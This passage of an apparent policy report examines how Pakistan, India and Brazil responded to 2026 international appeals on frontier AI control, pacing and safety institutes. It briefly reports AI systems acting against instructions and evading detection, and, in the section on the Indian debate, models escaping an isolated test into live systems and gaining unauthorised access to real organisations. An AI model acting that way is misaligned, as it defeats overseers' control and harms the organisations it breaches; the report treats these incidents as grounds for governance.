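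Rich countries were missing as well. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India among the absent AI powers. It counts 21 signatory countries, one more than the launch list, probably because two Finns signed. Britain's absence is odd because its prime minister had said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI. He evidently stayed off the list without opposing the call's aim.

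Nothing in the Call shows whom Norway and Finland had invited. Lack of contact is unlikely to explain the absence of at least India, Brazil and Barbados. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform among the week's initiatives. All three countries signed it alongside Kenya, Canada, Australia and the EU, which also supported the Call. They were willing to sign joint texts with these partners, but it remains unclear whether they objected to the content of the Call, wanted more time or never received a request.

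The Call stayed open for signatures after its launch. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in remarks published by Global Issues that it had the support of 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November. That is 12 more states than at the launch, but the Global Issues report does not name them, so it is unclear whether any are developing countries. Even if all 12 were developing members of the Group of 77, the Call would have had 14 such signatories, the same number as the Paris statement of February 2025, compared with 37 for the New Delhi declaration.

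### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and called a high-level meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Four outside speakers briefed the members: Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the safety report discussed earlier; Sam Altman, head of OpenAI; Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic; and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

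Bengio told the council that some leading companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He named three main threats: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. The last is outside this report's definition of frontier risk, but it is close to what many developing countries complain about. He also wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them.

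Altman said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align and monitor them and keep them safe. This is a stricter test than anything in the Call, because it applies before a model exists. Amodei warned of biological weapons and of capabilities that might grow faster than developers could control them. He proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation systems that states could use to assess frontier models.

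The governments disagreed most about speed. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (尚 and 谭, 2026), summarises the main positions. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, argued that capabilities had to develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, which is close to a definition of pacing. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, replied in effect that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause. The Russian delegate supported human control over AI but wanted each state to set its own controls, with international dialogue based on consensus. China's ambassador called for equal attention to development and security.

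The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes the American position as a rejection of international controls. Kratsios had also rejected them in New Delhi, before the incidents that prompted the Call. The incidents therefore prompted a group of mostly middle-sized governments to act, but the United States, which has the most frontier laboratories, kept its objection.

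### Pakistan's position on pacing

Pakistan, an elected member of the council, gave the most detailed response to pacing of any developing country. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that Pakistan took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but added that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping", as Jahangir and Hendrix report.

The first half of this position went further than the Call. Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that Dar wanted humans to stay in control of the structure of AI systems and to limit "the speed and nature of their future capabilities". The Call's signatories had asked for tests, standards and possibly an institution, but not for limits on speed.

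Dar objected that if a few actors set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back, existing gaps would widen and a safety agenda could become "a strategy of technological exclusion". He also said that decisions on uncontrolled AI "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", since everyone would bear the risks. He wanted governments to settle these questions in open forums under the UN, with universal participation.

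A slowdown at the frontier should in itself help the countries behind, because the leaders' advantage would grow more slowly. Dar's worry makes sense if the slowdown comes with restrictions on others, such as limits on who may buy advanced chips or download a powerful model. Some such restrictions may be hard to avoid, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous if a latecomer trains it. A safety threshold therefore has to apply to latecomers too, but a country still below it could see even a fair rule as shutting it out.

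Universal participation would give poorer states a say in such a rule and might make them more willing to accept it, but it could also prevent states from agreeing on any rule. At the same meeting, the United States rejected international controls and Russia insisted on consensus, so a forum that included every state and required consensus would struggle to set limits. Dar's demands for limits on speed and for universal decision-making are therefore difficult to satisfy together, though a UN body that only reported incidents and shared test results would face less resistance.

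The speech fits more than one of the explanations for why developing countries took up frontier risk. Dar mentioned AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which Pakistan has a material stake in preventing. He also supported a close partner's project by praising the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, a Chinese initiative of which Pakistan is a founding member. Much of the speech was about war, which is a different subject from the control of frontier models. Dar called for restraint in military AI because faster decisions could lead to miscalculation, an understandable concern for a nuclear-armed state.

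Like Dar, the Congolese foreign minister linked safety to participation, objecting to imported standards at the same meeting. Neither minister rejected safety rules as such.

### What 135 leaders were concerned about

Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017, and saw the increase as momentum. If each leader spoke for a different country, they represented about 70% of the UN's 193 members. The low count in 2017 is unsurprising, since few people outside the field had used a general-purpose AI model by then.

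The count is a good measure of how prominent AI had become in diplomacy, but it doesn't reliably measure concern about frontier risk. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, warned that the digital divide could become an AI divide, and asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, expressed a similar fear and connected AI infrastructure to cobalt and other critical minerals. Both worried about having too little AI. Measures to widen access would address that concern, while strict controls on powerful models could make it worse.

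Other leaders disagreed about regulation itself. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, wanted a UN convention on AI and said a common legal framework was "long overdue", a day after his foreign minister signed the less demanding Call. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate in advance and to limit the liability of companies that work with AI agents. Nigeria's vice-president rejected "paranoia" about AI. It is unclear whether Gill's total includes speeches like these last two, but a count of leaders who expressed worry about AI could easily combine people who want opposite policies.

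Jahangir and Hendrix quote from ten speeches in the general debate by governments outside the West and China. None of the quoted passages mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. The quotations are short, and the same article omits what Dar told the Security Council about cyberattacks, so some of the ten leaders may have discussed frontier risk elsewhere in their speeches. Still, many of them evidently wanted to emphasize access and a voice in the rules.

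The Call is a stricter measure. Thirty-two states had signed it by 20 November, so at most 32 of the 135 governments that raised concerns, fewer than one in four, had also supported its demands.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the next appeal on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes the appeal as continuing earlier work, including the companies' Seoul commitments, the Security Council meeting and the Call for Control. Unlike the participants in Macron's February 2025 summit, the signatories named cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

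Companies that build the models signed the text along with governments. The full version, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has three main commitments.

The signatories agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. This may be the most practical part for regulators in poorer countries, who could use the results to compare models without testing each one. The signatories will also create a public repository, which could hold testing tools and methods. The text also refers to an existing international network that could make evaluation methods more accessible in different regions.

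In another commitment, on responsibility for safety, developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting the models down, including during training and internal use. Covering these earlier stages matters because the incidents behind the appeals involved models being tested, which a rule on released products might miss. The developers said they would support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", whereas the Call for Control required testing before release.

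In the remaining commitment, governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording on incident reports is more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help.

Two passages matter particularly to countries that import AI. In the first, policymakers recognised that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. A clear rule would help a country whose hospitals or banks were harmed by a model built abroad, but the text does not contain one. In the second, on open models, developers acknowledged both the danger of people removing safeguards and the need to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. The wording does not call for the kind of ban that developing countries might regard as gatekeeping.

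The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories on 9 November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Sierra Leone and Bahrain both belong to the Group of 77, but only Sierra Leone counts as a developing country if the Gulf states are excluded. Kenya and South Africa, which had supported the Call for Control, were not on the list. Gill counted 17 states and ten developers by 20 November, but the published report again does not name them, so either country may have joined later.

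Sierra Leone is a low-income country with no frontier developer to regulate. A statement from the Office of the President, *Sierra Leone’s President Julius Maada Bio Calls For Stronger Global Cooperation*, combines frontier AI security with a demand for a greater African voice in global governance. Dar had combined similar demands, but Pakistan's name did not appear on the Call at its launch. The wish for a larger voice can therefore lead a government either to sign an appeal or to stay out of it, so it is a weak predictor by itself.

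The main criticism of the Paris Call came from CeSIA, a French AI safety group, which called it too weak. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions. Stanciuc lists ten companies that signed, one more than the Dutch list, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

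The text largely supports the criticism. Developers promised to be able to shut a model down, but the text sets no level of danger at which they must do so and no penalty if they refuse. The companies that made commitments at Seoul had at least promised to set thresholds and to hold back models they could not make safe. The Paris signatories built on those commitments without making them stricter.

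They did promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. In Britain or France, such an authority could put real pressure on a developer. A government without one would have to create one or rely on a foreign regulator whose decisions it cannot influence.

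## India: safety institute, summit host and BRICS chair

India signed the declarations of all four AI summits and hosted the most recent one, but it was not on the launch list of either appeal in autumn 2026. By then it had a safety institute and governance guidelines, and its technology minister had publicly praised tests for dangerous capabilities. But most of the safety projects its government has funded deal with deepfakes, bias and privacy, and its diplomats have argued against letting risk dominate international work on AI.

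### "AI for All" and the first attempts at rules

In India's 2018 strategy, "AI for All", NITI Aayog imagined the country as a "garage" where companies would develop AI for farming, health care and education, then offer it to other developing countries with similar problems. The hope of leading other developing countries has been part of Indian AI policy ever since.

The government kept to this approach after the release of ChatGPT. In April 2023 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, which is responsible for AI policy, told parliament that the government was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. It acknowledged concerns about discrimination, privacy and opaque decisions. Seven months later India signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised frontier risk, a kind of risk that India's own strategy had left out.

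The ministry's strictest intervention, an advisory issued on 1 March 2024, had little to do with frontier risk. It told online platforms to get explicit government permission before offering Indian users AI models that were unreliable or still being tested, and to ensure that their models did not discriminate or threaten the electoral process. The advisory followed a dispute over an answer Google's Gemini gave about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and came weeks before a general election. After entrepreneurs objected, a junior minister explained that start-ups were exempt. On 15 March the ministry issued a new version, which dropped the permission requirement and told platforms to label unreliable output instead.

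For two weeks India had therefore demanded state approval before a model's release, a requirement that none of the summit texts contained. But the ministry had no procedure for measuring what a model could do, and it was concerned about false or offensive answers. It might not have objected to a model that wrote excellent malicious code. The episode is better evidence of how sensitive the government was about elections, and how quickly it gave in to industry, than of any early concern about frontier models.

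### The debate before the institute

The idea of an Indian safety institute came from abroad. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to start a network of such institutes, and people in Indian government and industry began to discuss whether India should have one. *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri 2024), an essay based on conversations with them, describes two camps.

Supporters thought an institute on India's own terms would help prevent rich countries from setting global standards alone, and might inspire other countries in the Global South to follow. They also expected it to supply testing skills that the government lacked. Sceptics feared another regulatory bureaucracy in a field where several ministries already had their own views. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

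Hardly anyone in this account cited the harm a dangerous model could do to India itself. The supporters' main argument was about influence, which fits the diplomatic explanation. Their point about testing skills is closer to epistemic diffusion, since it depends on foreign institutes having developed expertise worth acquiring. The essay is a self-described set of "loose thoughts", so it can't show how common each view was, but it records the arguments made before the government had decided.

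Chaudhuri suggested separating the institute entirely from regulation and perhaps not calling it an institute. It could offer laboratories and cheap computing power to people working on agriculture, water or health, including technologists from Kenya and Nauru. This would help many countries, but it has little to do with frontier risk. The essay shows how easily "safety" could expand to include access and innovation in Indian discussions.

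Sahiba (2024), of the New Delhi think tank The Dialogue, made a narrower proposal in *India's AI Safety Institute*. She wanted safety rules for particular applications in health care, finance and logistics, because a model's harms depend on where people use it. She recommended a central hub with partners in universities, companies and civil society. She also wanted generous funding and research staff to track new harms continuously.

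### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Technology minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute at the end of January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the official launch notice, he also announced at the same event access to more than 18,000 graphics processors, a call for proposals for Indian foundation models and support for new applications. These other three announcements were about building and using more AI. Vaishnaw's only remark in the notice is about making technology accessible to people at the bottom of the economic pyramid.

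The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The hub sits inside the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme, which chooses themes and invites proposals. The spokes are universities, research bodies and companies that carry out the projects. This saves money at the start because India already has strong engineering schools and does not need to build a laboratory. But the design is poorly suited to testing frontier models, which often requires confidential access to an unreleased model, strict security and a team that repeats the tests for each new version. A company would probably hesitate to give that access to a changing group of institutions.

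The institute has no statute of its own. The IndiaAI Mission "incubates" it, and IndiaAI is a division under the technology ministry, so the institute depends on a ministry that also promotes the AI industry. The institute cannot compel a developer to hand over a model or report an incident, but most safety institutes elsewhere lack such powers too. India's differs from them in more important ways in its funding, staff and subject matter.

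In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The "Safe and Trusted AI" part, which includes the institute, received about 205 million rupees ($2.5 million), or 0.2% of the total, compared with 44% for computing capacity. Britain gave the taskforce that became its safety institute an initial £100 million, roughly fifty times as much. Indian salaries are lower and some university staff are already on the public payroll, so the difference in research effort is smaller than the difference in money, but still very large. The Indian institute's launch notice does not name a director or say how many staff it has.

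The first round of funding supported eight projects on what the government calls responsible AI. Their subjects included removing the influence of selected data from trained models, creating synthetic data, reducing bias, protecting privacy, explaining decisions and auditing algorithms. IndiaAI then invited proposals on five more themes: watermarks and labels, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress tests and deepfake detection.

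The second round produced five projects in 2025. Three are tools for detecting deepfakes, including one for faked voices in real time and one for forensic laboratories. A fourth measures gender bias in language models that give farming advice. The fifth is a penetration-testing tool, which attacks a generative AI system to find its weaknesses. It comes closest to frontier safety because researchers could adapt it to test a model's safeguards against dangerous requests.

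None of the 13 projects tests whether a frontier model can help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack by itself or escape human control, and there is no public record of the institute running such a test on its own. The institute never set out to test frontier models. It works mainly on bias, deepfakes, privacy and the suitability of AI for Indian conditions. IndiaAI described the plan in those terms at the launch, when it promised research on Indian datasets that would reflect the country's social, cultural and linguistic diversity.

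These subjects are reasonable for India. Fraudsters can already use faked voices to empty pensioners' bank accounts, and the country has hundreds of millions of internet users they could target. Foreign institutes are also unlikely to study how chatbots advise women farmers in Indian languages. But nothing in the institute's published programme would help the Indian government find out whether an unreleased model in California had a dangerous ability.

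### Innovation over restraint

In November 2025 the technology ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the fullest statement of domestic policy so far. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted them around seven principles. The third, "Innovation over Restraint," is that policy should put responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal. The seventh covers safety, resilience and sustainability.

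The committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumers and crime covered many of the harms. It preferred voluntary measures, technical safeguards and amendments to those laws where gaps appeared. It also recommended a national database of AI incidents and a group of senior officials to coordinate policy, with technical advice from the safety institute.

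The guidelines are India's most important domestic document on frontier risk, though they cover it only briefly. Their list of risks includes loss of control and threats to national security, such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The 2018 strategy included neither. The suggested remedies for loss of control, such as human oversight at critical decision points, would suit automated trading or a power grid better than a model that deceives its testers. The committee was thinking mainly about organisations that use AI, which makes sense because India has far more of them than developers.

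The principle of innovation over restraint matters most when the evidence is uncertain, because even a government that favours innovation can act on solid evidence of harm. Frontier risk is difficult to assess because the worst outcomes have not happened and developers hold much of the evidence. Officials who wait for proof of harm inside India will usually choose not to intervene. The guidelines leave room to change course, since the committee expected the government to review the law as capabilities developed, but they set no capability level that would trigger a review.

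Banking regulators had already gone into more detail. In August 2025 a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, proposed a framework for AI in finance, from which the ministry's committee adapted its seven principles. The bank's committee recommended stronger cybersecurity, deliberate attacks on AI systems to find their flaws, plans for keeping services running when AI fails, and a way to report incidents. A bank could use these measures against an intruder using a frontier model as well as against an ordinary failure. But they were only recommendations, and they covered the financial firms that use AI, not the companies whose models might assist the intruder.

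This work is the best Indian evidence for the material-stakes explanation, because the central bank was protecting something that the country could plainly lose. The bank also has inspectors and powers over the firms concerned, while the safety institute has neither. By May 2026 diplomats were discussing the subject too. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that foreign ministers of the BRICS group of emerging economies treated cybersecurity as a major priority when they met in New Delhi. They also made AI a priority, chiefly as an opportunity for growth that more countries should have access to.

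### Why India wanted the summit

India gained experience as a host before the AI summits began. In November 2022 it took the chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an alliance of 29 members, and used the position to bring in more experts from the Global South. Chaudhuri reports that people involved in the negotiations considered access to computing power at least as important as safety, which they saw as the main British and American concern. The partnership's declaration of December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, accordingly mentioned fair access to the resources needed to build competitive AI.

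Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and India took on hosting the next one. India had a diplomatic motive. Outlook Business' *Global South Looks Upto India and its Role in Global AI Landscape* quotes the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, as claiming a "special responsibility" for India at an event leading up to the summit. He pointed to other countries' interest in India's digital public infrastructure, the shared identity and payment systems that many Indian services run on. He also wanted safety to rest on Indian tools and self-assessment protocols for organisations.

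*India’s Priorities Paper for 81st UNGA*, from the Permanent Mission of India, sets out the government's aims at the UN for the year from September 2026. It lists AI among the areas in which India wants to "project its stewardship", beside climate change, yoga and counter-terrorism. India is also campaigning for a seat on the Security Council in 2028–29 and for reform of the council. Because it seeks votes from more than a hundred developing countries, it has good reason to champion access to AI, a cause most of them share.

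The choice of "impact" in the summit's name followed from the same priorities. In a statement at the UN before the summit, the Permanent Mission of India explained the word by asking whether AI improves health care for neglected communities, whether it helps farmers cope with climate risk, and whether it might widen existing inequalities. The diplomats argued that emerging and developing economies would account for most future users and most real-world uses, so their needs should shape the technology.

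By that measure, a model that performs very well in a laboratory but reaches nobody has no impact. The definition covers some harms, since AI that widened inequality would have a bad impact, but it is better suited to harms that people can observe once a product is in use. Frontier risk largely concerns events that governments hope to prevent, and a country can't measure the effect of a prevented attack. This made "impact" a poor heading for the Bletchley agenda even before officials began negotiating the text.

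India sometimes included safety in its appeals for access. In another UN statement, the Permanent Mission of India named "compute, data, skills, and safety" as the four things every country needed to close the AI divide. Here safety is a resource to share, like processors or training courses. This idea is compatible with frontier safety, though less so with limits on what developers may build. Poor countries do lack the means to test models, and the shared testing resources India promoted at the summit could in principle supply some.

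The summit also brought India a more tangible gain than anything in its declaration. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes an agreement made alongside the summit to install an Emirati-funded supercomputer in India. The two governments formalised the agreement in May. The machine will be among India's most powerful AI systems. It will use American chips, and Indian rules will require the data to stay in the country.

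Joshi concludes that complete technological sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries, and that India is managing its dependence on others instead of ending it. That dependence may also explain some of its caution about frontier rules. India buys the chips for its AI programme from foreign suppliers, so it would be vulnerable if a safety agreement led to tighter export controls on computing power. There is no direct evidence that fear of such controls decided India's policy, but it is consistent with how often Indian officials bring up access.

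A Chinese study from Fudan University on AI cooperation among the BRICS countries uses the New Delhi summit as a case study and describes it as the beginning of a "development-first path". Indian officials would probably accept that description, since they had publicly argued for such a path well before the summit.

### India's case at the UN

India's attitude to risk was already clear in September 2025, when the Security Council held an earlier debate on AI. Speaking for India in *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, George (2025) began with AI's potential for growth and social progress, even though the Council is the UN body responsible for international security. He then cited Modi's call in Paris for governance that would address risks, build trust, promote innovation and spread the benefits.

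The argument became sharper the following June, when the co-chairs of the UN's new scientific panel on AI, Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio, met member states. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), agreed that risks deserved rigorous study but said they "should not become the sole focus" of the panel's work. He wanted the panel to give equal attention to how developing countries could benefit, and urged it to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy.

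There is a fair case for this. The General Assembly's resolution gave the panel both subjects, and a scientific body that recommended policies might lose the trust of governments that disagreed with them. Parvathaneni also wanted the panel to remain independent, which would also protect its findings on risk. But the panel's 40 experts have limited time, and economists and development agencies already study how AI can help farmers and schools, while few institutions outside the rich countries and China can assess frontier models. If the panel divides its attention equally, India and other countries without their own testers may lose more than Britain or the United States.

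The priorities paper for the General Assembly's new session goes further in the same direction, with a paragraph on AI that appears in the chapter on development and does not mention risk or safety. India's guiding formula is MANAV, the Hindi word for "human", whose letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessibility and inclusion, and validity and legitimacy. Safety could fit under several of these but does not have its own letter, as national sovereignty does.

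### The BRICS declaration of September 2026

India chaired BRICS in 2026 and hosted its leaders in New Delhi on 12 and 13 September. The timing gave India an unusual opportunity because heads of the leading American laboratories had just called for slower gains in AI capability and the UN high-level week was about to begin. BRICS also included China, the only country besides the United States with several frontier developers.

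The BRICS leaders treated AI mainly as a source of growth. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi*, a Xinhua report (朱, 2026), summarises the declaration as recognising that AI offers "immense opportunities" for the economy and sustainable development. Mithun MK (2026), a critic, gives the fullest account of the rest in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, writing that the leaders called for access, safety, security and international cooperation, and promised digital skills. They recognised that AI carried risks but proposed no restraint on frontier development.

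The declaration had to suit every member, so it is weaker evidence of India's views than a speech by an Indian minister. In the text El Ciudadano published as *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026), the leaders reaffirm consensus as one of the group's principles. If India had wanted stronger language on frontier risk, another member could have blocked it. China had its own plans, and President Xi Jinping used the meeting to propose cooperation on open-source AI and language models. The members also had an existing position to fall back on, because the group had issued a separate statement on AI governance under Brazil's chairmanship in 2025.

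One leader, South African President Cyril Ramaphosa, did ask for more. Xinhua's *South Africa calls for inclusive BRICS AI framework* (2026) reports that he proposed an international mechanism for the independent scientific evaluation of AI. He also wanted compulsory reporting of serious incidents, safeguards that became stronger as models became more capable, and investment in developing countries' own AI. His proposal shows that a BRICS leader could call for frontier safeguards and national capacity in the same speech, so India's commitment to development did not oblige it to avoid discussing frontier risk, even within BRICS.

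### Each nation's right to its own models

Two weeks later, Jaishankar addressed the UN General Assembly. In the passage Jahangir and Hendrix selected, he defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including its own models and ways of using them, in line with national goals. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South.

Jaishankar's speech came five days after the launch of the Call for Control and three days after Altman and Amodei had addressed the Security Council. IANS's *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN* (2026) reports that he described AI as a source of both anxiety and hope, but the danger he named was that misuse would sharpen bias and weaken mutual respect. He connected this to a wider argument that the international order established in 1945 was giving way to a multipolar world, in which countries should pay more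 attention to one another's interests and cultures.

Another IANS report, *EAM Jaishankar calls for harnessing AI potential, mitigating emerging risks* (2026), emphasises preparing for AI's consequences and addressing the risks. The two reports' headlines could support opposite accounts of Indian policy. The details favour the account suggested by the first report's headline, because bias and disrespect are not frontier risks and a country can deal with them without a common international limit.

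Many other developing countries had similar worries about control. IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026) quotes Malaysia's foreign minister as objecting that the Global South could not simply become "a destination for data centres" while others made the decisions. India's answer was for each country to make its own decisions at home, while Pakistan and Barbados asked at the same session for rules that every state could help to shape. The difference matters because a country's control over its own models does not protect it from a dangerous one developed elsewhere.

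Jaishankar's principle is hard to reconcile with binding international limits, but the two conflict less in practice. Indian developers work well below the frontier, so a limit on only the most powerful models would leave them free for some years to build systems for Indian languages and services. India could have supported such a limit and kept its right to national models. It would probably object that the same limit might stop Indian companies once they catch up.

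### The Indian debate on slowing AI

The Indian government has not endorsed pacing. Mithun MK observed in mid-September that the government had built forums and missions but had never publicly argued that some technical progress might need to slow. The reported passages of Jaishankar's later speech do not make that argument either. But India has not rejected the idea as bluntly as the United States did, so its position has to be inferred from what it defends: national choice, wider access, and innovation before restraint.

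Indian commentators have been much more willing to discuss frontier risk. Mithun MK argues from incidents rather than forecasts. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated test and reached Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. He advises governments not to base policy on one researcher's prediction of extinction, but also not to wait for the worst case when smaller failures keep happening.

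He proposes that India open talks with the United States, China and other frontier states on a temporary agreement with a fixed review date. Companies would admit independent evaluators to their training systems, and governments would agree on capability levels that would trigger more tests or a halt. In return, India would insist on public computing resources and local-language systems, because a pause without them "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy". This demand responds to the same fear of gatekeeping that Pakistan's foreign minister raised at the Security Council nine days later. The proposal's weak point is India's leverage, because the country has a huge number of users and a respected diplomatic service but no frontier model whose development it could offer to pause.

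The companies' motives are also disputed. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspect that the executives who support a slowdown may be serving themselves, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Business Standard's editorial *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) expected self-regulation to be difficult. Both points favour government rules over laboratories' promises. A rule can be good even if a company wants it for selfish reasons, and outsiders can check the rule more easily than the motive.

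Others have asked India to take a larger role. Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), whose title refers to the Indian ideal of non-violence, argued that the country could not be "a bystander to superintelligence". Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) called on India to use legislation to shape AI safety and set an example for emerging economies. These articles show that mainstream Indian newspapers were publishing concerns about extreme risk by September 2026, but not that those concerns had reached the cabinet.

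The main counterargument is about priorities. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India was not yet pushing the frontier, so adoption and its consequences were the more immediate concern. Open Magazine's *Why Amitabh Kant says India doesn't need to win the AI Race* reports a related view from Kant, who ran NITI Aayog when it wrote the 2018 strategy. He thinks India can succeed by applying AI to cities, clean energy and industry, without building the biggest models.

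The view that India does not need the most powerful models is compatible with pacing their development. If that view is right, India loses little when other countries develop them more slowly, and its companies gain time to adopt the ones that already exist. Some improvements, such as cheaper or more reliable medical tools, would arrive later, however. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely the severe harms are, and the Indian government has published no estimate of that.

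### Safety on India's terms, or development under a new label

On one reading of this record, India has taken up safety on its own terms. It has an institute, a list of risks that includes loss of control, and research on harms that foreign laboratories neglect. Its officials never agreed that "AI safety" should mean only the dangers that most worried Britain in 2023. Vaishnaw's foreword to the international safety report fits this reading well because it tied safety to inclusion. So does the emphasis on Indian languages, since Indian researchers are better placed than most to test safeguards in them.

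On the other reading, India has kept the development framing and relabelled part of it. The eight projects in the first round would have fitted the 2018 strategy, which already covered privacy and bias. The institute receives a tiny share of the funding for a programme whose main purpose is to expand AI. India had its greatest influence over an international text as host in February 2026, and that text did not contain the word "risk".

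The first reading explains what India chose to study, and those choices are defensible. The second is more convincing on frontier risk because it also explains what is missing. If the government had adapted the Bletchley agenda to Indian conditions, it would have tested whether frontier models help someone attack Indian banks, or whether their safeguards fail when someone asks in an Indian language for help making a weapon. Such tests would be local, useful and directly relevant to severe harm, but there is no sign of them among the institute's projects. "New label" does suggest concealment, however, and there was little of that, since Indian officials said repeatedly what they wanted from AI.

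### India on the five signs

| Sign | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a statement on the risks | Bletchley and Seoul; absent from the launch of both 2026 appeals | Yes, until 2024 |
| Names the risks at home | Loss of control and attacks on infrastructure appear in the 2025 guidelines | Partly |
| Creates a responsible body | IndiaAI Safety Institute, without announced tests for dangerous capabilities | Partly |
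| Gives it staff and money | About $2.5 million for the whole safety part of the mission; no published staff numbers | Weak |
| Imposes duties on developers | None that concern frontier risk | No |

The result for domestic documents is the most debatable. A strict reader could mark it "no", since the guidelines mention loss of control only briefly and set no threshold. But the phrase appears in a national policy that no foreign host drafted, and officials can cite it if they later want to do more. The institute also deserves some credit, because a government that decided to test frontier models could assign the work to it instead of creating a new body.

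India does impose duties on technology companies when it considers a harm urgent. In February 2026, after deepfakes had reached Indian voters and celebrities, the technology ministry required online platforms to label AI-generated images, audio and video, and cut the time for removing unlawful content after an official order to three hours. These binding rules affect some of the same American companies that build frontier models, so weakness and a general dislike of regulation don't fully explain why India has no duties on frontier AI.

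## Brazil: an AI bill, BRICS and the president's warnings

Brazil has no AI safety institute, unlike India, but it has gone further towards regulating frontier developers, for whom India has written no duties. In December 2024 Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would make developers of powerful general-purpose models document their tests and the remaining risks. By mid-November 2026 no vote on it had been reported in the lower house. In June 2026 President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called AI a monster and predicted that people would lose control of it. Two months later he announced 2.3 billion reais of investment in AI.

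### The 2021 strategy and the 2024 plan

The science ministry issued Brazil's first AI strategy in April 2021. Senado Federal's *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), an evaluation of AI policy for the Senate's science committee, lists the strategy's six aims. Five concern research funding, barriers to innovation, training, the standing of Brazilian AI abroad, and cooperation between government, industry and universities. Only the sixth, helping to develop ethical principles, deals with harm. The evaluation criticised the strategy for lacking baseline figures for measuring progress, although the rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, had been science minister when it was issued.

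Lula's government added a much larger investment plan in July 2024. Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia's *IA para o Bem de Todos* (2024), the version that went to the national science council, has 54 main actions and a budget of R$23.03 billion (about $4.1 billion) up to 2028. The government wanted one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers and Portuguese language models trained on Brazilian data.

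| Part of the plan | R$ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation in business | 13,790 | 59.9% |
| Infrastructure and development | 5,790 | 25.1% |
| Public services | 1,760 | 7.6% |
| Training and wider use | 1,150 | 5.0% |
| Immediate projects | 435 | 1.9% |
| Regulation and governance | 103 | 0.4% |

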